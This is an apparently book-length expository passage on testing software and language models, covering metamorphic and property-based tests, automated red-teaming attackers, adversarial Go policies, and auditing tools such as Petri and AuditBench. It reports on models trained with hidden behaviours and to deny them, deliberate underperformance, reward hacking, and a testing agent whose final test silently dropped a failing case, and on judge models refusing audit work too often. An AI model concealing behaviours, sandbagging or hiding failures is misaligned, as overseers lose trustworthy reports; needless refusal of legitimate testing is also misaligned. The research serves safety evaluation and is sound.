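The testing tool must keep the customer's record between the two requests. Testing an agent can take even more preparation. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks a user to confirm a cancellation only after checking that the booking is eligible. To test the confirmation, the tester has to lead the conversation to that point. *AdaT²* (2026) describes a banking agent that may change an account only after the user correctly gives two of four personal details. This rule would make a good property, but a generator of single messages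 could hardly test it if users give the details over several turns.

Because the refund flaw is in ordinary code, the developers could replace the language model with a stand-in that always proposes the refund the customer asks for. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) similarly uses scripted replies to make tests repeatable. The developers could then try thousands of pairs cheaply, but would learn nothing about how the real model responds to customers.

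### When nobody knows the right answer

A test can easily check whether refunds total more than $100, but often nobody has a stored answer or a simple rule for judging the output. A differential oracle compares the output with that of another program, or another function of the same program. One test in the study by Naziri and colleagues compared a database's text-replacement function with Python's. Given an empty text, Python returned an empty text, as expected, while the database returned no value and a warning. The database's developers confirmed the bug and merged a fix the next day. But a differential test passes if the two programs share a mistake, as many did in the missile-defence experiments.

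Testers can also use metamorphic relations, like those behind CheckList's invariance and directional tests. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces the method to a 1998 proposal by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu. The test runs the program on a source input and on a changed version, called the follow-up input, and compares the results. For example, a function that squares numbers must give the same answer for x and −x, and a tester can check that the two answers match without knowing the correct one.

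For the refund assistant, one such relation is that once a customer has received $100, a further request must not change the total refunded. The faulty code violates this relation because it pays the customer again.

A relation can also sound right but be wrong. A developer might assume that splitting one request into two equal ones never changes the total paid. This holds for $80, but correct code would reject a single $120 request and pay the first of two $60 requests. The test would then report a failure in a program that follows its specification.

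*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) observes that testers guess relations, extract them from existing material or collect them from crowds, so they can't be sure the relations are valid. Mathematical optimisation is an exception, because its theory supplies relations that testers can prove.

The 2026 study *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* describes a test for software that reads YAML, a format for configuration files. The test was based on the mistaken assumption that spaces at the end of a file never matter. They do in some files, so the test produced false alarms. After the researchers showed ChatGPT examples and had it repair the test, false alarms of this kind disappeared, but others remained.

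### Metamorphic tests of language models

Metamorphic relations are attractive for testing language models because many different replies can be acceptable. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. Under the most common kind, the answer should stay the same after a change to the input, such as a paraphrase or a typing error. They ran 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all much older than today's leading models.

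In 561,267 tests, the models broke the expected relation 18% of the time. The rate for individual relations ranged from almost 0% to 80%. The researchers read more than 900 of the failures and judged about 62% of them to be real. They had sampled equally from each combination of model, task and relation, so 62% is not an estimate of the share of all failures that were real. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the testing tool, the false-alarm rate varied from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task.

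The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. In one case, the program that added spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made a question about the capital of Chile hard to understand. Other false alarms came from comparing the answers. If a model describes Charles II first as Charles I's "son" and then as his "successor", both answers are right although the wording differs.

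The researchers used a language program to score how similar two answers were, and treated a score above 0.8 as the same meaning. They chose their cutoffs by hand to reduce false alarms, accepting that the oracle would miss 25% of the real failures in a preliminary sample. A refund test with such an oracle might also treat "We have refunded $60" and "We have refunded $120" as the same answer, since the sentences are nearly identical.

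All the source inputs came from collections with stored answers, so Cho and colleagues could compare the two ways of checking. These are approximate shares of all tests.

| | First answer matched the stored one | First answer did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

When a model's first answer didn't match the stored answer, the relation usually still held, because the model tended to make a similar mistake on the changed input. A metamorphic test can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. But in 11% of tests, the relation failed even though the first answer was right. Some of these are false alarms, and others are failures on the changed input that checking the first answer alone would have missed.

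Testers can screen generated tests before using them. *SANE* (2026), a system for testing models that score text, requires that the relation fit what the scorer is supposed to measure, that the new text contain the intended change, and that the relation apply to that particular text. For instance, adding an insult should normally raise a toxicity score, but perhaps not if the text quotes the insult to condemn it.

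Screening can remove good tests too. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) used a language program to check whether each changed text kept its meaning. People agreed with its decision on 94.7% of the texts it accepted, but judged many of the texts it rejected to be valid. If the screening program and the model under test make errors on the same wording, screening could remove the tests that would expose a failure.

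### Random answers

A property-based test normally relies on the same input always giving the same result. Cho and colleagues took all 99,099 tests that had failed in their experiment and ran each one nine more times. Only 28% failed all ten times, and 38% failed in half of the runs or fewer. They did not rerun tests that had passed, so the experiment can't show how many failures a single run misses.

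Randomness also makes it harder to decide what counts as passing. Suppose a model breaks a property on 1% of replies, whatever the input. A test with 100 inputs then fails with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The same test can fail on some runs and pass on others. For a strict rule, such as a refund limit, one confirmed failure is enough to show a fault. For a rule about tone or helpfulness, developers have to choose an acceptable failure rate, and their beliefs about what matters again influence that choice. Terragni suggests testing the same relations whenever the model or its instructions change and checking whether the failure rate rises.

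Shrinking also becomes less reliable. If a simpler input fails only half the time, a library that tries it once will discard it half the time. Trying each input several times helps but requires more calls to the model.

### What developers choose to test

De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues (2027), in *Property-based testing in Python*, classified 367 tests from open-source projects by the kind of property they checked. The largest group, 30%, compared the program with a trusted implementation. About 17% checked that something stayed constant, such as the length of a list, and 14% checked that applying an operation and then its inverse returned the original value.

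None of the 367 checked idempotence, which means doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. A shop would want this property in case a customer sees no confirmation and resends a refund request. Many programs have no use for it, so the lack of these checks doesn't prove that these projects missed any bugs. But developers seem to prefer properties with a ready-made answer to compare against.

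Developers also favour ready-made generators. Three quarters of the tests used generators that come with Hypothesis, most often for whole numbers. In 213 questions about Hypothesis on the programming forum Stack Overflow, the most common subject was how to generate data. A developer who finds sequences of customer requests hard to generate may test with single numbers instead.

About one test in seven set its own number of inputs, most commonly 10 instead of the default 100. If a fault appears on 5% of inputs, a test with 100 random inputs misses it about 0.6% of the time, and a test with 10 misses it about 60% of the time.

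A generator that can produce the right input may still do so too rarely. For example, if a generator ends a conversation with 50% probability after each request, only one conversation in 512 reaches a tenth request. *Tuning Random Generators* (Tjoa and Garg, 2025) introduced a way to adjust such probabilities automatically. Generators tuned to produce varied and valid inputs found bugs 3.1 to 7.4 times faster. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to prove how often a generator produces particular inputs. A developer could use these methods to make long conversations more common, but would first have to suspect that conversation length matters.

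### Tests written by language models

Language models can now write the property, the generator and the oracle. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4.1 a six-step procedure. The agent identifies what to test, reads the code and documentation, proposes properties, writes tests, runs them and evaluates any failures, and reports the bugs it classifies as real.

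The agent produced 984 bug reports when run on 100 Python packages. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn at random from the 80% that a language model had rated highest. They judged 28 to be real bugs and 16 to be worth reporting to the package's maintainers. The share of real bugs among all 984 reports could be lower, because the sample left out the lowest-rated reports.

One of the bugs was in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work. A function that should never return negative random numbers sometimes did, because of rounding errors. The maintainers accepted a fix. To find the bug, the agent needed only the rule that the numbers should never be negative, and no one had to guess which inputs would cause the error.

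The agent's instructions limited it to testing properties that the code is explicitly claimed to have. This avoids many false alarms, but the agent would ignore behaviour that nobody wrote down, much like the Oulu students who mostly tested what was in their specification.

Jing and colleagues measured how many bugs such agents miss. They planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, divided them among 100 problems and gave each agent the documentation. They used two prompts. The open-ended one required the agent to find untested behaviour and write a test that failed. The other required it to use Hypothesis, write at least five tests and cover the documented rules. The table gives the average share of bugs each model found.

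| Model | Open-ended prompt | Property-based prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Opus 4.8 improved most. With the open-ended prompt, it usually stopped after exposing one bug. It found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but every bug in only 12%. A shorter prompt that required Hypothesis and asked it to cover the whole specification raised its score almost as much as the full prompt, so it probably didn't improve by learning a better way to test. Because the shorter prompt changed both the tool and the goal, the experiment can't separate their effects, but the researchers think the goal mattered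 more.

Different prompts and models also found different bugs. Jing and colleagues counted a bug as reliably found if a model with a given prompt found it in at least two of three runs. Sonnet 4.6 with the property-based prompt, the best single combination, reliably found 317 of the 365 bugs. Sonnet 4.6's two prompts together covered 95.1%. The eight models other than Opus 4.8, with two prompts each, together covered 363 bugs, or 99.5%. Most of the improvement over the best single combination came from adding Sonnet 4.6's second prompt rather than other models.

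When agents failed with the property-based prompt, the cause was often the generator. In a sample of these failures, 31% occurred because the agent had set the generator to discard the inputs that would have revealed the bug. In another 31%, the agent had drawn values from too narrow a range, as in the refund test with amounts up to $50.

One of the two bugs that no combination reliably found was in a library for two-way dictionaries, which can look up values by key or keys by value. Updating one such dictionary with another triggered the bug on most inputs, but agents rarely tested that. As with the second refund, more random values would not have helped.

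These percentages don't predict how many bugs an agent would find in ordinary software. Jing and colleagues planted only bugs that break a documented rule and that a generator can reach. They also removed problems that both Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 had solved completely in a trial, which probably lowered those two models' scores.

### Ten larger programs and their fuzzers

Naziri and colleagues used the agent from the 2025 study, with the newer Claude Opus 5, to test software other than Python libraries. The ten programs they tested included databases, compilers (which turn source code into a form computers can run), and software for remote login. They reported 180 bugs. Maintainers have confirmed 65 as new and rejected three. Another 44 were bugs that other people had also reported, and the rest await a response.

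The researchers also classified a sample of 500 tests by where the tested property came from. They estimate that 78% of the agent's tests checked something stated in the documentation and 14% checked something stated in the code. Language models did most of the classifying, and two of them agreed on the source only 75% of the time.

Some documented rules are hard to check because the program's output doesn't show whether it followed them. The manual for cronie, which runs jobs at set times, explains which lines in a file are settings and which are jobs. Cronie doesn't show how it read a line, but it accepts at most 1,000 settings. The agent wrote 1,000 settings, then added the line it wanted to check. If cronie reported an error, it had read that line as another setting. A tester who knew the rule but not the limit might have concluded that the rule couldn't be tested.

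For four of the programs, Naziri and colleagues compared the agent's tests with fuzzers designed for that kind of program. Each tool ran for 12 hours. The table shows how many of the code's branches each tool covered and how many different crashes it found.

| Program | Agent's coverage compared with the best fuzzer | Agent's crashes | Fuzzers' crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC and Clang (compilers) | 73–79% | 4 | MetaMut 23, GrayC 4 |
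| PostgreSQL (database) | 85% | 0 | SQLancer 0 |
| PyTorch (machine learning) | about 110% | 1 | FlashFuzz 1, Centaur 0 |

The agent and the fuzzers found none of the same compiler crashes. On the compilers and PostgreSQL, the agent wrote tests for only 30 features of each program, while the fuzzers could explore everything, so the coverage figures favour the fuzzers.

But the fuzzers mostly looked for crashes. SQLancer also checked one fixed relation between a database query and the parts it splits into. A compiler that produces a wrong result without crashing would pass MetaMut's test. Of the 180 bugs the researchers reported from the agent's tests, 156 were wrong results, which a test can find only by checking some property of the correct result. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that a fuzzer supplies the inputs and a language model extracts properties from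 the documentation.

### Which failures people dismiss

After a test fails, someone has to decide whether the program or the test is wrong. Naziri and colleagues checked 30 of the agent's failures from an early run and judged only nine to be real bugs. Developers therefore have good reason to screen failures, but they can dismiss a real bug if they believe the input could never occur.

In the search that led to the 180 reports, a language model discarded failures it classified as false alarms. The researchers reviewed every bug they reported but not the discarded failures, so nobody knows how many of those were real bugs.

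An agent can also hide a failure by changing its test's input generator. While testing a PyTorch function that rearranges data, the agent reported a failure when it gave the function no dimensions to rearrange. Its final test no longer generated that case, so anyone who kept only the test would have lost the discovery. Another of the agent's tests discarded any query that PostgreSQL rejected, so it could not detect PostgreSQL wrongly rejecting a valid query. Naziri and colleagues recommend keeping the agent's reports and recording every input it excludes.

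Sometimes only the maintainers can say whether a failure is a bug. Maaz and colleagues describe a function for calculating the date of Easter that sometimes returned a date that wasn't a Sunday. Its maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use an older calendar, though they agreed that it was confusing. Even the two researchers who reviewed the 50 reports often disagreed at first, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 1 would be perfect.

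A developer could dismiss a failure of the refund test in the same way. If the test fails on a $60 request followed by another, the developer might reply that customers only ever ask once. The agent's instructions include checking whether the code that calls a function could ever supply the failing input. This check is sensible, but a developer who wrongly believes that no customer asks twice will get it wrong.

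Teams could check their dismissals by having someone else review a random sample. If the reviewer examines 60 of 600 dismissed failures and finds no real bugs, the team can be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of the 600 are real bugs, though that could still be as many as 30.

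## Automated adversaries

An automated adversary is a program, often itself a language model, that searches for failures and uses earlier results to decide what to try next. It can find failures that a property-based test would rarely reach, because such a test usually draws each input at random, regardless of earlier results. But people still choose what counts as a failure, where the search begins and what kinds of input the adversary may try.

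### The search loop

Most automated adversaries repeat four steps:

1. Propose an input, x.
2. Run the target system on x and record its response, y.
3. Give the response a score, R(y), which is higher when the system behaves worse.
4. Use the score to decide which inputs to propose next.

In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks that adapted to the model's replies did far better than fixed tricks such as encoding a request or splitting it up.

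Suppose the shop runs an adversary against its refund assistant and scores each reply for rudeness. A polite reply that pays a second $60 scores zero, so nothing steers the adversary back to that conversation. It will get better at provoking rude replies but will probably never report an overpayment.

If the score is the total paid to the customer, one $60 request scores 60 and a second raises the score to 120. The adversary doesn't need to suspect that repeated requests matter. Suppose that in each round it makes one random change to its best conversation so far, and that one change in ten adds another request. The chance that it never tries this in 50 rounds is

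0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

Someone still has to let the adversary send more than one request and make sure the test system keeps the customer's record.

The score should also reward the adversary for getting closer to a failure. If the shop's code allowed at most $10 per request, the total would pass $100 only at the eleventh request. A score equal to the total would rise with each $10 payment, while a score that recorded only whether the total had passed $100 would stay at zero for the first ten requests. A score based on the largest single payment would repeat the code's mistake and never reveal it.

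### Sampling from a language model

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a large DeepMind chatbot for offensive replies. They gave another copy of the underlying model the start of a list of questions to ask someone, and had it write half a million questions. A smaller model trained to recognise offensive text classed 18,444 of the chatbot's answers (3.7%) as offensive.

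This first method didn't learn from its results. In a second one, the researchers put some of the earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples. They picked each question with a probability proportional to

e^(r/T)

where r is the estimated probability that the chatbot's answer was offensive and T was set to 0.1. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore e^8, or about 3,000, times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.1. The new questions drew offensive answers more often and were about as varied as before.

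With other prompts, the researchers found that the chatbot gave out real hospital phone numbers as its own contact details. The attacker wrote the questions, but only after the researchers had thought to test for contact details.

### Why reinforcement learning repeats itself

Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself, so that it becomes more likely to write inputs that score well. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the usual objective roughly as

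maximise E[R(y)] − β · D(π, π₀)

Here π is the attacker's current probability of writing each input, and π₀ is the original language model's. D measures how far apart the two are, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The penalty discourages the attacker from writing gibberish.

When Perez and colleagues used a weak penalty, more than 40% of the attacker's questions led to offensive answers. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had converged on one successful pattern.

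Training an automated attacker to maximize its success rate encourages it to rely on one attack. Suppose attack A works 90% of the time and attack B 89%. An attacker that divides its tries equally succeeds 89.5% of the time. Without a penalty for departing from ordinary text, it does best by using only A, even if B exposes a completely different fault. A stronger penalty preserves more variety, but it also pulls the attacker back towards ordinary text, which may rarely cause a failure.

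The attacker can even settle on prompts that don't work. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker to make a small language model produce toxic text. With a reward for varied prompts, the share of toxic outputs rose from under 1% to 31%. Without that reward, the attacker wrote prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them produced toxic text.

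### Rewarding new attacks

Hong and colleagues added three terms to the objective:

maximise E[R(y) − λ₀ log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x)] − β · D(π, π₀)

The term with log π(x) rewards the attacker for keeping its choices random. B₁ and B₂ measure how much an input differs from everything the attacker has already tried. B₁ falls when the input shares many sequences of words with earlier inputs, and B₂ falls when its meaning is close to theirs, as judged by a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers. The λs set the weight of each term. An attack earns less reward each time the attacker repeats it, so the attacker has to keep looking for new ones.

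When the target's task was to continue a piece of text, this method drew about as many toxic responses as ordinary reinforcement learning, but its inputs were much more varied. When the task was to follow instructions, its inputs were both more varied and more likely to draw toxic responses. A rival method that rewarded variety in the target's responses did not make the inputs more varied.

What counts as novel depends on how the developers measure it. A hundred pretexts for a single refund would score as varied on both of Hong's measures, while the same $60 request sent twice would score as repetitive, even though only the repetition exposes the flaw. A novelty reward based on wording could therefore steer the adversary away from the flaw. The shop could instead measure novelty in the sequence of payments, if someone thought payments should vary.

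### Filling in a grid

Quality-diversity search divides the possible inputs into cells and looks for the best attack in each. If d(x) is the cell that input x belongs to and f(x) is its score, the aim for every cell z is to find

the x with the highest f(x), among all x with d(x) = z

The program stores one input per cell. It changes a stored input to make a new one, x′, and works out which cell x′ belongs to. If that cell is empty or holds an input with a lower score, the program stores x′ there. A very successful attack can replace only the input in its own cell, so it can't crowd out all the others.

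*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this to language models with a grid of ten kinds of risk by ten styles of attack. In each round, the program chose a stored prompt and a different cell, and had a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell. A judge model compared the target's responses to the new prompt and the cell's current prompt, and the program kept the prompt that produced the less safe response. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts worked against two Llama models and 98% against two others. The program did worse when it started from scratch each time instead of rewriting stored prompts.

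A full grid can still contain many copies of one attack. Samvelyan and colleagues rejected new prompts that were too similar to the ones they came from. Without this filter, the attack success rate rose to 99%, but a measure of shared wording also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have preferred the more repetitive collection.

People also choose the grid's axes. If the refund developers chose tone and pretext, they could fill every cell with single requests. If they scored money paid out and allowed several requests, the adversary might fill every cell with the same double refund, worded differently. The grid would appear to hold 100 failures, but they would all come from one fault in the code.

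More recent systems vary in how they define coverage. *AutoPI* (2026), which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in what they read, uses a published classification of attack techniques. The paper notes that Google's testing of Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but that Google hasn't published how it categorizes them or how many it covered.

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, did not use a fixed grid. Their program groups similar prompts into "species" as it finds them and uses the groups to decide which prompts to combine or change. They compared two measures of similarity on the same 3,139 prompts. Comparing the prompts' meanings produced groups whose prompts mostly shared a topic. Checking whether two prompts implied each other produced a few large groups of mixed topics with one of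 the grouping methods.

The researchers then ran each version of the search ten times, with 2,000 tests per run. The highest-scoring prompts became less varied in every version, and keeping more species did not reliably prevent this. Without the grid, the researchers no longer had to choose its axes, but they did have to choose a measure of similarity, and that choice changed which attacks the program treated as different.

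### When the judge is wrong

An automated adversary searches for prompts whose responses score well, even if the judge has scored them wrongly. Samvelyan and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make models help with cyberattacks. The automated judge counted every stored prompt as a success for all four models tested. Human experts agreed on 92% and 94% of the prompts for two of the models, but on only 80% for each of the other two.

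Casper and colleagues compared two judges when they tried to make GPT-3 state falsehoods. The control was a classifier trained on an existing collection of true and false claims. With this judge, the attacker learned to write toxic nonsense, which the classifier reliably labelled false.

For the other judge, the researchers looked at GPT-3's outputs first. They paid people to label 20,000 of them and trained a classifier on the labels. Many outputs were opinions or too vague to be true or false, so they added a "neither" category. With this classifier, the attacker generated prompts about American politics, and GPT-3's responses touched on subjects that often attract misinformation. Looking at the outputs first let the researchers correct their idea of what counted as a failure, though they had still decided in advance to look for falsehoods.

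Casper and colleagues also argue that searching for a failure has limited value if developers can already recognise it automatically, because they could filter it out. This applies well to the refund assistant, since code that can add up a customer's payments for the adversary's score can also block the second payment. But the shop believed it already had such a block, and running the adversary would show that the block didn't work. Hong and colleagues point out that a chatbot with a filter may have to generate several replies before one passes, and sometimes none will.

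A judge can also miss failures, and the adversary will then abandon the inputs that caused them. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for calling a reply harmful, although this produces more false alarms for people to check.

Even an accurate judge can give a misleading score if the score combines how often a model answers with how often the attack succeeds when it does. In the study of Claude models, one search method succeeded on 8.75% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 5.02% against Fable 5. On a matched set of prompts, Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% and Fable 5 answered 56.1%. Among the prompts that each model answered, the success rates were closer, at 12.1% and 9.7%, so much of the difference came from how often the models refused to answer. With another method, based on persuasion, the difference remained even among answered prompts.

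### Weak players that beat strong Go programs

The board game Go avoids most of these problems with the score, because the rules decide who wins. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to beat.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers instead trained an adversary, which started with random play, against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with weaker versions. The adversary could make only legal moves, but it could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. The researchers trained it only to win and did not specify a weakness for it to look for.

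The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, or looking ahead. At that setting, KataGo was comparable to one of Europe's top 100 players. The adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained another one. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

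This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting the researchers consider much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary lost to human amateurs. Someone looking for KataGo's weaknesses would naturally have tried stronger play, and most people would have dismissed the kind of play that beat it.

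People had used KataGo as a training partner since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before the adversary found it. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90% of the time.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to the program's training. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program when that program used 4,096 steps of search. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. For the second repair, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built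 a Go program with a different kind of neural network.

| Repair | New attack | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
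| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Different neural network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. The adversary in the fifth row, which won 81% of games, won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 steps. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attack in the first row won only 27% of games at 65,536 steps. But each repaired program remained vulnerable to some version of the ring attack, even though people can easily learn to defend against it.

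The starting point of a search affected which attacks it found. To get more variety, the researchers started some searches from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack. One of these searches found the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. A rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from taking a stone back, and the adversary revives a group of its own that had seemed lost. Another search still led to a ring. Blocking a known attack and searching again seems to be a good way to find further weaknesses, though many may be versions of the first.

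Language models show a similar difference between old and new attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse attack prompts that their searches had found. This cut the success rate of other prompts from those searches from 92% to 0.3%, but when they ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. Developers who tested only the old prompts would have thought the problem was almost solved.

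### Auditor models

Some adversaries build whole situations rather than single prompts. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic announced in 2025, does this with three language models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The auditor reads a short description of a behaviour to look for and generates a scenario. It then plays the user and simulates the results of any software tools that the target tries to use. The judge reads the transcript and scores how strongly the behaviour appeared, usually from 1 to 10.

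An automated auditor could test the refund assistant over many turns while keeping track of an invented customer's payment history. But the flaw is in the shop's code, so the auditor would have to call that code to find it. If the auditor made up the payment system's responses instead, it might invent a system that correctly refuses the second refund.

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how much Petri's scores depend on the material the auditor receives. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and the targets were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some auditors received an existing program's code as inspiration, which earlier research had found could make scenarios more realistic. Others received transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark.

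One of the behaviours was reward hacking, in which a model uses an unintended workaround to appear to complete a task. Here the tasks were impossible coding problems. The table shows average scores from about 20 audits per condition.

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Code | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
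| Grok and DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok and Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The code sharply lowered the scores when Grok was the auditor. GPT-5.6's scores were already near the minimum, so they had little room to fall. Slater and colleagues suggest that the code may have limited what the auditor came up with, or that targets may cheat less when a task looks real. The first explanation would mean that the auditor missed failures, and the second that the less realistic tests exaggerated them.

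Scores rose in all four pairs when the auditors received the transcripts, but the researchers had also given them the benchmark's abstract to explain the transcripts. New auditors who received only the abstract showed most of the same increase. The auditors apparently benefited mainly from a better description of what to look for, as a human tester might, and less from studying the target's habits.

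The researchers then changed the description of reward hacking and replaced the single program with a library of several. Code again lowered the scores in three of the four pairs, but the transcripts no longer raised them. For the other two behaviours, complying with harmful requests and agreeing with a user's bad idea, neither code nor transcripts had a consistent effect. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, for instance, code lowered the score for agreeing with users from 5.7 to 4.1 when the target was DeepSeek but raised it from 3.4 to 5.0 when the target was Grok.

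A low Petri score may not mean that the target behaves well. With no extra material, DeepSeek scored 1.7 for reward hacking with one auditor and 3.9 with the other. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors before relying on the results. Their scores came from three judge models that agreed moderately with each other, and no people checked the scores.

### Looking for planted behaviours

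When an auditor finds nothing, developers usually can't tell whether there was anything to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, got round this by training models to have known hidden behaviours. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. They taught each one in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to admit to it, which gave

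14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models

An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an investigation as successful if any guess was right, and ran each one 16 times. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat alone.

When the agent could also read the results of earlier Petri audits, its success rate fell to 30.9%. Those audits used Petri's default instructions, which mostly concern dramatic situations such as opportunities for sabotage. The audit results helped with some behaviours. The agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri. But it identified models with a strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 without Petri.

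Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as the others, and half of those agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. Like the people in Wason's task, they focused on hypotheses they already had.

The most successful tools used another language model to write many varied inputs, ran them all and gave the agent the results. The best raised the success rate to 58.0%. When the agent had the same techniques but had to write the inputs itself, it did no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of these techniques, the agent never used it.

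One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, since it had no reason to vary the user's employer. One of its tools had the target write the user's side of a conversation. The invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent tried different employers and noticed the favouritism. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The refund developers had no such clue about which feature to vary.

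The tools worked less well on models the researchers had made harder to audit. For the hardest group, average success was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. The researchers had deliberately trained each behaviour into its model and knew it was there, so natural faults could be even harder to find.

### People and automated testers compared

Sheshadri and colleagues also describe two experiments from 2025 in which people looked for planted behaviours. In one, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of pleasing the system that scored it. In the other, teams that could only talk to the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. These results can't be compared directly with the agent's 35.5%, because the people studied different models and behaviours with different tools.

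Automated testers are easier to study because researchers can rerun the same investigation, while people can't start again once they know the answer. Automated testers also produce far more tests, but when Perez and colleagues compared equal numbers of questions, one of their reinforcement-learning attackers only matched paid human writers in variety and success. The human writers attacked more openly, as about 36% of their questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from the automated methods. Using both would therefore cover more kinds of question than using either alone.

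Differences in instructions make it harder to compare human red-teamers with attacking models. In their review of red-team exercises, Feffer and colleagues found that people usually receive an objective and a list of things they must not do. Attacking models usually receive a role to play and are often told that no ethical limits apply. If the models find more failures, the difference may come from the instructions. Feffer and colleagues conclude that people still have a large influence on the results of automated red-teaming because they write the instructions.

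Automated testers can also refuse tasks. In the study by Slater and colleagues, safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 from auditing for harmful compliance unless it had received the code. The researchers also had to replace their first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it refused too often. A team that relied on one model could fail to test the behaviour it was most worried about.

In Go, people and programs built on each other's discoveries. The adversary found the ring attack, and people learned to use it. Online players then found other arrangements of stones that fooled KataGo, and its developer added those to its training too.

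## Solvers

A property-based test or an automated adversary tries inputs one at a time, so it can miss a failure if it never tries an input that triggers it. A solver covers every input at once by taking a set of logical constraints and either finding values that satisfy them or proving that none exist. Testers no longer have to guess which values will expose a fault, but they must describe the program, its surroundings and the rule it has to follow, and a proof applies only to what they described.

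### Testing as a search for a contradiction

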